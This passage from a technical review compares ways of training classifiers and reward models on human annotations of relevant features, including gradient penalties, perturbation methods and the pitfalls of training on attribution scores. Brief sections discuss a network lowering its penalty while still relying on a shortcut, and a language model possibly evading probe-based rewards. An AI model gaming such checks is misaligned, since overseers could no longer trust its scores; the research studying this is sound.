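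An explanation penalty is one of the four objectives, so the total does not show what it contributed. Ying and colleagues therefore gave random annotations to one objective at a time and correct ones to the other three.

| Objective with random annotations | Accuracy on shifted questions (%) |
|---|---|
| None (full VisFIS) | 43.8 |
| Sufficiency: answer from the relevant objects alone | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty: be unsure when they are missing | 41.9 |
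| Alignment: match attribution to the annotation | 39.6 |
| Invariance: penalise attribution on irrelevant objects | 44.2 |

The explanation penalty worked just as well when it penalised attribution on randomly chosen objects, so its annotations contributed nothing measurable within this combination. The alignment objective, which also acts on attributions, depended on correct annotations and lost 4.2 points without them. This suggests that training a model to base its answers on relevant objects can work even when penalising attribution on irrelevant ones does not.

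With random annotations, the sufficiency objective hides objects the model needs while still training it to give the right answer, which teaches it to guess. Some of the 7.1-point fall therefore reflects harm from the random annotations rather than the benefit of good ones.

Ying and colleagues found little correlation across models between plausible explanations and correct answers (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). Full VisFIS was 7 points more accurate than the ordinary model, but its explanations were less plausible, with a rank correlation to the annotations of 0.23 compared with 0.29.

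For single answers, the link between plausibility (how well an explanation matched the annotation) and correctness depended on *faithfulness*, the paper's term for fidelity. An explanation counted as faithful if keeping only its top-ranked objects preserved the model's confidence, or if removing those objects reduced it. Across 4 million predictions, when the explanation was faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time if the explanation fully matched the annotation and about 12.5% of the time if it matched as poorly as possible. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility made essentially no difference.

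They read this as support for training on explanations, provided the explanations are faithful, but note that the trends are not necessarily causal. Easy questions could produce the same pattern, since a model may both answer them correctly and respond to the obvious object. In practice, checking faithfulness also requires an ablation test. In CLEVR-XAI, even the explanations came from hiding all objects but one. The finding that plausible and faithful explanations accompany correct answers is therefore largely about ablation tests, and it does not support a gradient map that nobody has checked for faithfulness.

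Ying and colleagues used ablation tests to measure how well each model answered from the relevant objects alone and how stable its answers were when irrelevant objects changed. Across models, these scores correlated only weakly with accuracy on shifted questions (0.33 and 0.16), while accuracy on ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.86. The shift was in the mix of questions, which tests on image regions don't address. Ordinary accuracy is not a reliable substitute in general, since the pneumonia networks had validation AUCs around 0.9 but test AUCs below 0.4.

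### Why a study needs random annotations

Without random annotations, an experimenter who adds a penalty and sees accuracy rise cannot tell whether the annotator's knowledge caused the improvement. The penalty may instead have slowed learning, shrunk all gradients or changed which epoch looked best. Random masks preserve these side effects but remove the annotator's knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues used misplaced masks for the same purpose.

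In such a control, the random masks should cover as much of the input as the real ones, because a larger mask makes a stronger penalty. The experimenter should tune the penalty weight separately for each kind of mask, or the real masks get an unfair advantage. The experiment also needs a third model, trained without annotations. VisFIS beat its random version by 10.5 points on CLEVR-XAI, but 3.5 of those points came from random annotations making the model worse than no annotations.

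*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) trained the attention weights of a vision transformer to match records of where people look in photographs, and trained a control on the same records assigned to the wrong photographs. The model with the correct records matched human gaze better than the control on all five measures, so the match between record and photograph mattered. But the control also moved towards the human tendency to look more at living things than at objects. The gap in attention between the two grew from 0.021 to 0.029 with correct records and to 0.025 with shuffled ones, so about half of the increase did not depend on what people had looked at in each photograph.

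Classification accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, distorted and unusual photographs. Knights presents this as alignment without a loss of accuracy. But the model's attention maps may have changed while the features it used to classify did not. The result is equally compatible with both explanations, and he ran no ablation test that could distinguish between them. When he tried the equivalent procedure on a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM maps, agreement with human gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

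## Perturbing the marked features instead of penalising gradients

A developer can use an annotator's masks without computing any attribution. If the coloured patch is irrelevant, changing it should not change the diagnosis, so the developer can alter the pixels under the mask during training and still require the correct label. Sufficiency, the most successful objective in the clothing benchmark, did this with one fixed replacement for the background. Heo and colleagues consider every change to the marked features up to a chosen size.

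### Random, adversarial and interval-bound training

Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \gamma \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + m_n \odot \epsilon),\, y_n\big) \Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $m_n$ is the mask, $\kappa$ is the most that any marked feature may change, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the loss on the worst altered copy of the input. Nobody can find the exact worst copy for a large network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations.

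Avg-Ex adds Gaussian noise to the marked features and averages the loss over several noisy copies.

PGD-Ex perturbs the marked features using projected gradient descent, a standard way to find small changes that make a network fail. At each step, it computes how the loss responds to each marked feature, moves the features in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any that have left the permitted range. After seven steps, the network trains on the result.

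IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each marked feature with the interval from $x-\kappa$ to $x+\kappa$ and computes, layer by layer, an interval guaranteed to contain each output. Training then minimises the worst-case loss, which uses the lowest logit in the computed interval for the correct class and the highest for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest logit in this case, no change to the marked features within $\kappa$ can alter the prediction.

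The two-input model with logit $0.5c + \tanh(5s)$ shows how these methods differ from a gradient penalty. At $c = s = 1$, the gradient on the shortcut is only 0.0009. But with $\kappa = 2$, $s$ can range from $-1$ to 3, so the logit can range from $-0.5$ to 1.5. The lower end is on the wrong side of zero, so IBP-Ex assigns the model a high loss. Avg-Ex with a noise standard deviation of 0.3 would miss the problem, because the prediction changes only when $s$ falls below about $-0.11$, which happens roughly once in 10,000 draws. PGD-Ex can explore large changes, but it uses the input gradient to choose a direction. If the output is exactly flat around the training input, that gradient is zero and the search cannot move unless it starts from a random point.

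IBP-Ex avoids this problem, but its intervals are wider than necessary because it does not track how quantities are related. For example, if $u$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places $u - u$ between $-1$ and 1, although it is always zero. The excess width grows from layer to layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for small networks. On the skin lesions, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, the gradient penalty 2.3 times, and PGD-Ex 4.9 times.

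### What the theory supports

Heo and colleagues' first theorem concerned gradient penalties and concluded that they need very smooth functions. Theorem 2 makes the case for perturbations, again with a Gaussian process. It depends on a quantity called *coverage*, $C$, which is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. The theorem states that

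$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max},$$

where $\alpha/\beta$ is small for smooth functions, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from an input to its nearest training example, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. If training achieves a low loss for every value of the shortcut, $C$ is zero, and the bound is zero however rough the function is.

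The idea is sound, because a function that is correct at closely spaced points can stray far between them only if it is steep. But the proof underestimates how steep the function can be. It limits the slope along the shortcut to $\delta_{\max} f_{\max}/\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the length scale. For example, with training points $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, outputs $-1$ and 1, and $\theta = 10$, this limit is at most 0.01 on the square between the points, but the fitted function has a slope of about 0.5 at the centre. A safer version would use the function's actual maximum slope $L$, so that the output differs by at most $LC$ from its value at the nearest covered input. Good coverage still helps, but a developer also has to know $L$. $C$ may also be large if the shortcut can change by more than $\kappa$, the largest change that training covers.

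Proposition 1 describes a weakness of perturbation training. Suppose that $D$ marked features all equal the correct output $y$ exactly, while the only core feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. If Avg-Ex adds independent noise with variance 1 to each marked feature, the best linear model has the weights

$$w_{\text{marked}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \text{ for each marked feature}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

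With $K = 10$, the core feature gets 91% of the total weight when there is one marked feature, 50% when there are 10, and 1% when there are 1,000. The noise cancels out when the model averages many marked features, so together they still predict the answer very well. The same thing happens with an image patch that contains thousands of pixels.

The proof depends on independent noise. If Avg-Ex shifted all the marked features by the same random amount, averaging would not remove the noise, and the core feature would keep 91% of the weight for any $D$. Adversarial changes do not cancel out in a linear model either, because the worst change moves every marked feature in its harmful direction. It shifts the output by $\kappa$ times the sum of the absolute marked weights, however many features the model spreads them across. Heo and colleagues extend the warning to PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex because the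 worst change is hard to find or bound in a deep network when many features can vary.

### Results on four datasets

Heo and colleagues made Decoy MNIST harder by filling half of each image with the decoy, whose colour reveals the digit, and randomly switching the positions of the digit and the decoy. In the validation and test images the decoy indicates a wrong digit, so accuracy on them is a swap test. Heo and colleagues also used the sugar-beet leaf images that Schramowski and colleagues studied, replacing the background of the test images with an average pixel value. They divided the skin lesions into benign ones with a patch, benign ones without a patch, and malignant ones. The fourth dataset contains six classes from Salient ImageNet, in which masks distinguish core from spurious regions.

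The first three columns of the table give accuracy, in per cent, on the class or group where the network did worst. The last two give overall accuracy on Salient ImageNet, with and without noise on the spurious regions.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions | Salient ImageNet, intact | Salient ImageNet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
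| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – | – |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – | – |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 94.6 | 93.8 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – | – |

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex beat the gradient penalty on every dataset where Heo and colleagues tried them, although the margins were small on Decoy MNIST. Avg-Ex did not, which fits Proposition 1. Results depended heavily on the size of the permitted change, $\kappa$. On Decoy MNIST, PGD-Ex's average accuracy across the digits was 16.5% with practically no change permitted, 19.1% with $\kappa = 0.1$, and 74.6% with $\kappa = 2$.

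Combining the gradient penalty with a perturbation method brought by far the largest gain on Decoy MNIST. Each method alone got at most 59% of the worst digit right at the settings Heo and colleagues reported, but together they reached about 95%. The gradient penalty also did better than penalties on other attributions, which is less expected. Integrated gradients would have exposed the shortcut in the tanh model, but penalising them got only 17.6% of the worst digit right, and 62.1% in combination with PGD-Ex.

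The leaf images are the best evidence for perturbations on a shortcut that nobody added deliberately. On Salient ImageNet, noise on the spurious regions lowered the ordinary network's score by 8.9 points, the gradient-penalised network's by 6.1, the PGD-Ex network's by 3.6 and the combined method's by 0.8. This comparison favours PGD-Ex somewhat, because its training also alters the marked regions.

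The skin-lesion result is weaker than it appears in the table. With PGD-Ex, accuracy on benign lesions without patches rose from 55.9% to 65.4%, but accuracy on malignant lesions, which also have no patches, fell from 79.6% to 71.7%. The average of the two groups rose only from 67.8% to 68.6%. It was 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 70.0% with PGD-Ex and the penalty together. A network that predicted "benign" more often would show much the same pattern, and its worst-group accuracy would rise without the network getting better at telling the lesions apart.

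An ablation test in the appendix gives more direct evidence of reliance. Heo and colleagues covered the patches on benign lesions with an average colour that resembles skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty, so all three kinds of network still used the patch. PGD-Ex's new accuracy is close to its 65.4% on benign lesions that never had a patch, so the patch probably explains most of the difference between the two benign groups. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points. Heo and colleagues did not run the test on the ordinary or gradient-penalised networks, so it does not show how much training had reduced the reliance.

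### Very different gradients, similar accuracy

To find out why the combination worked so well on Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues measured the networks' gradients on training images. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex, which is about 2,900 times larger. Yet the two networks had similar accuracy on the worst digit, 46.2% with the gradient penalty and 47.6% with IBP-Ex, and averaged 72.5% and 68.1% over all digits. A developer judging by gradient size would have expected the first network to ignore the decoy and the second to depend on it.

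Dividing the gradient on the decoy by the gradient on the digit reverses the order. The median ratio was 0.26 for the gradient penalty and 0.05 for IBP-Ex. Heo and colleagues attribute this to *over-smoothing*. The penalty applies to the gradient on the decoy, but the easiest way to reduce that gradient may be to make the network less responsive to everything, including the digit. IBP-Ex strengthened the response to the digit but did not fully suppress the response to the decoy. If this explanation is right, the two methods fail for different reasons and could compensate for each other.

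This explanation fits the numbers, but neither the gradient nor the ratio measures reliance cleanly. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 multiplies their gradients by 1,000 without changing any predicted class. The ratio removes this scale problem, but it still describes only tiny changes around training images, in which the decoy and the digit always agree. A median can also be small even when a minority of images have large gradients. A network that barely recognises digits can fail the swap test about as often as one that recognises them well but follows the decoy. Testing the networks on digits without a decoy would help to separate these cases, since an over-smoothed network should do badly there too.

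### Penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a region around each input. Their method, R4, is short for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss is

$$L = \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon} \big\|\, m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|_2 .$$

The maximum covers every change $\xi$ to the marked features up to size $\epsilon$. Unlike the 2017 loss, this one penalises a function that is flat at the training input but steep nearby.

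A low value of the R4 penalty supports a guarantee about large changes. Suppose that the masked gradient has length at most $d$ throughout the ball, and let $u$ be a change to the marked features of length $r$ that stays inside it. Adding up the slopes along the straight line from $x$ to $x+u$ gives

$$|f(x+u)-f(x)| = \left|\int_0^1 \nabla_x f(x+tu)\cdot u\; dt\right| \le d\,r .$$

Only the masked gradient matters, because $u$ is zero outside the mask. If $f$ is the difference between two classes' logits and exceeds $dr$ at the training input, the change cannot reverse the decision between those classes.

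Ghitu and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to derive a looser bound, $dr(1+r/2)$, where $r$ is the size of the ball. They say that a limit on the gradient also limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, but this is not true in general. The slope of $(d/\omega)\sin(\omega s)$ never exceeds $d$, but its second derivative reaches $d\omega$, which grows without limit as $\omega$ increases. The integral avoids this problem because it uses no second derivatives.

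The guarantee is of little use if the ball is small. The table shows the largest slope R4 would find around the training point $s=1$ in the tanh model.

| Radius of the ball | Lowest value of $s$ reached | Largest slope on $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

With a radius of 0.2, the bound of 0.0013 on the logit's change is correct inside the ball. But the shortcut's other value, $-1$, is a distance of 2 away, and changing $s$ that far reverses the prediction. A radius of 1 is enough for the penalty to reach the steep part of the curve, but a guarantee about changing $s$ to $-1$ requires a radius of 2. In images, the length of a change also grows with the number of marked pixels. Changing each of 1,000 pixels by 0.1 gives a length of 3.2, so a large patch needs a very small $d$. The ball also surrounds only masked training images,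 so it may not contain a malignant lesion with a patch.

Like Heo and colleagues, Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. Rand-R4 samples random changes and takes the largest result, Adv-R4 searches with gradient steps, and Cert-R4 applies interval arithmetic to the forward pass and back-propagation. Only Cert-R4 gives an upper limit, because the other two can miss the worst point.

Unlike the objective, the formulas for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes between the training input and the altered input, not how large it is. The logit $3s$ depends entirely on the shortcut, but its gradient is 3 everywhere, so the change is zero. A loss that followed the formulas literally would not penalise this logit, and the bound would require a separate limit on the gradient at the training input.

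Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on a version of Decoy MNIST with corner patches, on skin images with similar patches (Decoy DERM), and on film reviews that began with "spielberg" if positive and "jonah" if negative. They also used the ISIC lesions and the leaves. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Film reviews | ISIC | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
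| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| SmoothGrad penalty | 85.3 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The SmoothGrad penalty brought little improvement, perhaps because a steep spot can be lost in an average but would show up in a maximum. Cert-R4 was best on three of the four datasets where Ghitu and colleagues ran it, but its accuracy fell quickly when they changed the size of the network, and they could not use it on the larger pretrained networks. They used Adv-R4 instead on Salient ImageNet, where it matched the ordinary network's 99.1% accuracy and was more sensitive than the other networks to noise on core regions relative to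 spurious ones.

The ISIC networks also rank differently by gradient and by accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the gradient on the marked features could vary when those features changed. The average range was 0.0017 for the gradient penalty and 1.4 for Rand-R4, yet Rand-R4's worst-group accuracy was 15 points higher. The gradient-penalised network was almost as insensitive to the core features, with a range of 0.002, so it had probably learned little from either set of features. This looks like the over-smoothing that Heo and colleagues described.

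In an appendix experiment, Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images with masks while leaving weight decay at its best setting. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of two older methods, the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex, hardly changed, but it fell quickly when they altered the weight decay. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay, and its accuracy collapsed only when they removed all the masks. Some of the benefit credited to the gradient penalty may therefore come from the general smoothing that accompanies it. In a separate test of faulty masks, enlarging the masks did the most harm to R4 because they then covered core features, while shrinking them had little effect.

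Ghitu and colleagues also argue that R4 handles many marked features better than IBP-Ex does. For a linear model with $k$ marked features, they bound the length of the marked weights by $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\epsilon$ under IBP-Ex and by $\tau$ under R4, where $\tau$ is a tolerance. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ appears only because they consider changing one feature at a time. If the output moves by at most $\tau$ when all the features can change together, the bound is $\tau/\epsilon$ for any $k$. Also, $\tau$ is a change in output in the IBP-Ex bound but a gradient in the R4 bound. The experiments therefore support R4 better than this argument does.

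### Training on pairs that differ only in the shortcut

Both approaches need a ball large enough to include the change that matters. A developer who knows what the change looks like can instead show the network the two versions directly. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of images with the same content but a different shortcut, such as the same bird on a land background and on a water background.

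The method compares the network's *rationales* for the two images in each pair. A rationale records how much each last-layer feature contributes to each class. A corrective loss pulls the two rationales together and keeps rationales of different classes apart, so that the network cannot satisfy the loss by treating all images alike. Each training step applies this loss first, then the ordinary classification loss. If the network gives different answers to the two images in too many pairs, the classification update shrinks to a fraction of the corrective update.

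They tested the method on Waterbirds-100, where every training image of a waterbird has a water background and every landbird has a land background. With 124 pairs, equal to 2.6% of the training set, the method reached 86.3% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. With only 40 pairs, it reached 83.9%. The best method that penalises attribution outside a box around the bird reached 56.1%, and ordinary training reached 37.9%.

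This large gap does not come from the choice of loss alone. The pairs contain waterbirds on land, which the training set lacks, while a box around the bird only marks its location. Surner and colleagues made the pairs by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, which is also how the Waterbirds test images were made. A fairer comparison would train the model with the attribution penalty on the same extra images.

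Pairs of images can also define a shortcut, such as colour, that does not occupy a separate region of the image. Surner and colleagues used red and green copies of handwritten digits in a task where colour predicts the label in training and the opposite label in the test. Ordinary training scored 16.1% on the test, their method 72.8%, and a network trained on greyscale digits 73.1%. The result depends on the paired images differing only in the shortcut. To separate hair colour from gender in photographs of celebrities, Surner and colleagues had an image generator change the person's gender, which often altered other features too. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, still below the 88.9% of a method that uses group labels.

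### Learning from human feedback

People who train a robot or a game-playing agent can also point out what matters. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced EXPAND, in which a trainer labels an agent's actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the relevant objects. EXPAND treats everything outside the boxes as marked irrelevant, blurs those pixels in several ways, and trains the agent to give the same answers as before the blurring.

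The agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect after action $a$ in state $s$. Besides applying the trainer's labels to the blurred copies $s_1,\dots,s_g$, EXPAND adds the loss

$$L_I = \frac1g\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\big|\,Q(s,a)-Q(s_i,a)\,\big|,$$

where $A$ is the set of actions. The loss is zero if blurring the marked pixels does not change any of the values.

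Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with an attention-alignment loss, which penalises the difference between the agent's saliency map and the trainer's boxes. They tested both on a small taxi game and four Atari games, using trained agents in place of human trainers. The agent trained with the alignment loss failed to learn a usable strategy in any of the five games. EXPAND learned faster than an agent with only good/bad labels in four games and matched it in the fifth, *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the taxi game and *Pong*, EXPAND needed 35% less experience to come close to the best possible play.

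Blurring the whole image or cropping it at random did not help, and in some games it made learning worse, so the position of the boxes mattered. This control is stronger evidence for EXPAND than the failure of attention alignment. That failure may reflect one unstable implementation, and Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the boxes conflicted with seeking reward. They measured how quickly the agents learned, not whether the agents had stopped using a shortcut, so the result is little evidence about reliance.

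In a small study on the driving game *Enduro*, drawing boxes did not take human trainers much extra effort. In up to 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes, compared with 2,405 without them. The agent trained with boxes did better.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies perturbations to a learned *reward model*, which scores how well a robot's behaviour matches what a person wants. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from demonstrations. Suppose a person guides a robot arm around a laptop, and the arm also stays close to the person. The demonstration alone does not show which of the two mattered. If the person adds "Stay away from the laptop", a language model can mark which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are irrelevant to the instruction.

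Their masking loss adds random noise to one marked element at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_j m_j\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \text{instruction}) - r(s\mid \text{instruction})\,\big| ,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise on element $j$. This captures larger changes than a gradient does, but it can miss a reward that depends on two irrelevant elements when either is enough on its own.

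Hwang and colleagues compared this loss with setting the marked elements to zero and with using no mask at all. To reach similar performance in simulation, zeroing needed up to 33% more demonstrations than the masking loss, and training without masks needed 4.7 times as many. Zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, probably because a wrong mask deletes information the reward needs.

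On a real robot, Hwang and colleagues also added noise to irrelevant elements and measured how much the reward varied. It varied least with the masking loss, as expected for a model trained on similar noise. The behaviour that the learned reward selected is better evidence. Its shortfall from the best available behaviour, measured by the person's true preferences, was 59.4% smaller with perfect masks than without masks, and 44.8% smaller with masks from the language model. They did not test a gradient penalty, so their results show that perturbations help but not that they work better than penalising gradients.

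Many reward models learn instead from comparisons, in which a person says which of two options is better. No published study appears to compare a gradient penalty with perturbations of the marked features on such a model. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows why a behavioural test is needed. It describes reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons that predicted held-out comparisons accurately, but agents that optimised the learned rewards did poorly on the real task. The models still rated these agents above ones trained on the true reward.

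The closest work to such a comparison is *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which asks people which features decided their choice and treats the rest as irrelevant. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, the method swaps an irrelevant feature, such as weight, between the two mushrooms and keeps the person's answer. Training on both these swaps and direct comparisons of single features worked better than training on either alone. But the rewards in these experiments are linear in the features, so a gradient would describe large changes as well as small ones, and a gradient penalty would not have the weakness that perturbations are meant to fix.

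*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains text reward models on pairs of answers that differ in irrelevant ways, labelled as ties, and on pairs that differ in one aspect of quality. This raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%, without anyone having to list the irrelevant features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead aligns the model's internal representation of a robot's behaviour with the reason a person gives for preferring it. This reduced the influence of distracting features, but because the method constrains a representation, a developer would still need a swap test to check whether the reward had stopped depending on them.

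## Attribution scores as a training target

A developer may find almost no attribution on the coloured patches after training a skin-lesion classifier with an explanation penalty. This is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the patches than the same finding would be for a network trained without the penalty.

An attribution score is a proxy for a model's reliance on a feature. The input gradient measures the slope of the output at particular photographs. In ordinary networks, a steep slope on a feature often goes with reliance on it, as it did when Adebayo and colleagues placed birds on sky backgrounds.

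Many networks fit the training data with a low attribution score, and some of them rely on the shortcut. The two-input model $0.5c + \tanh(5s)$ is a constructed example, and VGG-16 on the knee X-rays is a trained one. VGG-16's gradients on the tags were as small as a clean network's, but shuffling the tags still changed the grades it assigned.

Training on an attribution score selects for a low score, whatever its cause. The optimiser uses only the loss and its derivatives, so if two networks classify the training photographs equally well and have equally low penalties, nothing in the loss favours the one that ignores the patch.

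So a low score after training can come from a network that uses the shortcut or from one that doesn't. This makes the score weaker evidence only if training also cleans up the maps of networks that go on using the shortcut. Training might instead stop most networks from using the shortcut and leave it visible in the maps of the rest, in which case a clean map would still separate the two kinds. On the knee X-rays, training did clean up the maps of networks that still used the shortcut. Results on the clothing benchmark suggest the same, since the penalties moved attribution onto the garments much more than they improved accuracy.

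### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the version most people know, that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. Dembinsky and colleagues apply this to their own results. Agreement between an attribution map and an annotation is a proxy for a change in behaviour, and training can improve the agreement without a matching change in behaviour.

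The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is too strong, because some measures remain useful after they become targets. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the proxy and $\xi$ is the discrepancy, and considers what happens to $G$ as $M$ becomes very high. In the best case, $G$ and $M$ stay correlated and $G$ reaches its maximum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome gets worse as extreme values of the discrepancy become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. The correlation first falls to zero, and optimising the proxy further achieves nothing. It can then turn negative, and further optimisation lowers $G$.

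Explanation penalties have produced results at both ends of this range. On the original Decoy MNIST, lowering the penalty also removed reliance on the shortcut. In the two-input model, a steeper curve lowers the penalty while reliance on the shortcut grows. The mathematical result about extreme values does not carry over directly, because a penalty cannot fall below zero, but it does suggest that citing Goodhart's law is not enough. The important question is how often a network that relies on the shortcut ends up with a clean attribution map.

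### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a developer has 200 networks, of which 100 rely on the patch and 100 do not. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Clean maps among 100 non-reliant networks | Clean maps among 100 reliant networks | Share of clean maps that come from non-reliant networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the score | 90 | 20 | 90 / 110 = 82% |
| After training on the score | 95 | 80 | 95 / 175 = 54% |

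Before training on the score, a clean map raises the chance that a network ignores the patch from 50% to 82%. Afterwards it raises the chance only to 54%, although more of the maps are clean. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

$$\frac{P(\text{non-reliant}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{reliant}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{non-reliant})}{P(\text{reliant})}\times\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{non-reliant})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{reliant})} .$$

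The last fraction, which measures the strength of the evidence, falls from $90/20 = 4.5$ to $95/80 \approx 1.2$. Most non-reliant networks already had clean maps, so training can produce many more new clean maps among the reliant networks. If training continued until every network had a clean map, the fraction would be 1 and the map would carry no information.

Training on the score weakens an unclean map as evidence less than it weakens a clean one. Before training, 80 of the 90 unclean maps (89%) come from networks that rely on the shortcut. Afterwards, 20 of 25 (80%) do. A failed check is therefore still a good reason to suspect that a network relies on the shortcut, even though a passed check is little evidence that it doesn't.

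Real rates will differ from these. Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags and found that maps from normal and reliant networks looked almost equally bad, so training had little evidence to destroy in that case. An experimenter could estimate the rates by training many networks with and without a penalty, sorting them with a swap test and counting the clean maps in each group. Dembinsky and colleagues have published the results of all their experiments, which might be enough for a first estimate.

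### When removing the dependence is the easier solution

It may be easier for gradient descent to make the model stop using the patch than to make it keep using the patch with a flat gradient. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this kind of argument about language models in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Gradient descent generally finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. The added term therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well at its task only by defeating it. If the model can also do well in a desirable way, defeating the term only has to be harder than learning that alternative.

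Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the principle "not fighting backprop" in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). *Features as Rewards* (2026), by his colleagues Prasad, Watts and others, tested a version of it on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, to try to reduce the model's false claims. The reward came from *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They scored how well the model retracted or corrected a doubtful claim. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could increase its reward only by changing what it wrote.

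After training, the model made 10% fewer false claims on its own. With the full system, which also flags doubtful claims and picks the best of 32 attempted corrections, the reduction was 58%. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less. The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but they accept that further training might change this. The evidence is behavioural because another language model with web search judged the claims, but the same model had labelled the examples used to train the probes.

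This result is encouraging for rewards of that kind, but explanation penalties lack its main safeguard, the frozen copy. An attribution computed on a frozen copy would describe the copy, so the developer has to compute it on the network in training, which can then change its own score. The reward in Goodfire's experiment also gave the model no reason to invent facts, whereas the classification loss on the ISIC photographs rewards a network for using the patch until it can recognise the lesions without it. The strength of that incentive depends on how hard the lesions are to learn.

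Even if the objection is correct, the map still adds little. Suppose that the penalty raises the share of networks that ignore the patch from 50% to 80%, and that clean maps still appear for 95% of those networks and 80% of the ones that rely on it. A network with a clean map then has an 83% chance of ignoring the patch, about the same as in the example before any training on the score. But the developer could have said 80% without looking at the map. Nearly all of the confidence comes from knowing that the training method works, which the developer can only learn from earlier tests of behaviour.

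### Attributions that are harder to satisfy superficially

A stricter attribution method should pass fewer networks that still rely on the shortcut. Cert-R4, which computes an upper limit on the gradient in a neighbourhood, can provide a proof instead of statistical evidence. If a developer certifies that the gradient stays small all the way from one value of the shortcut to another, swapping those values cannot change the output much, however hard the developer trained on the certificate.

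This is the best answer to the argument, but it covers few cases so far. Cert-R4 does not scale to large pretrained networks, and its limit applies only near the masked training images.

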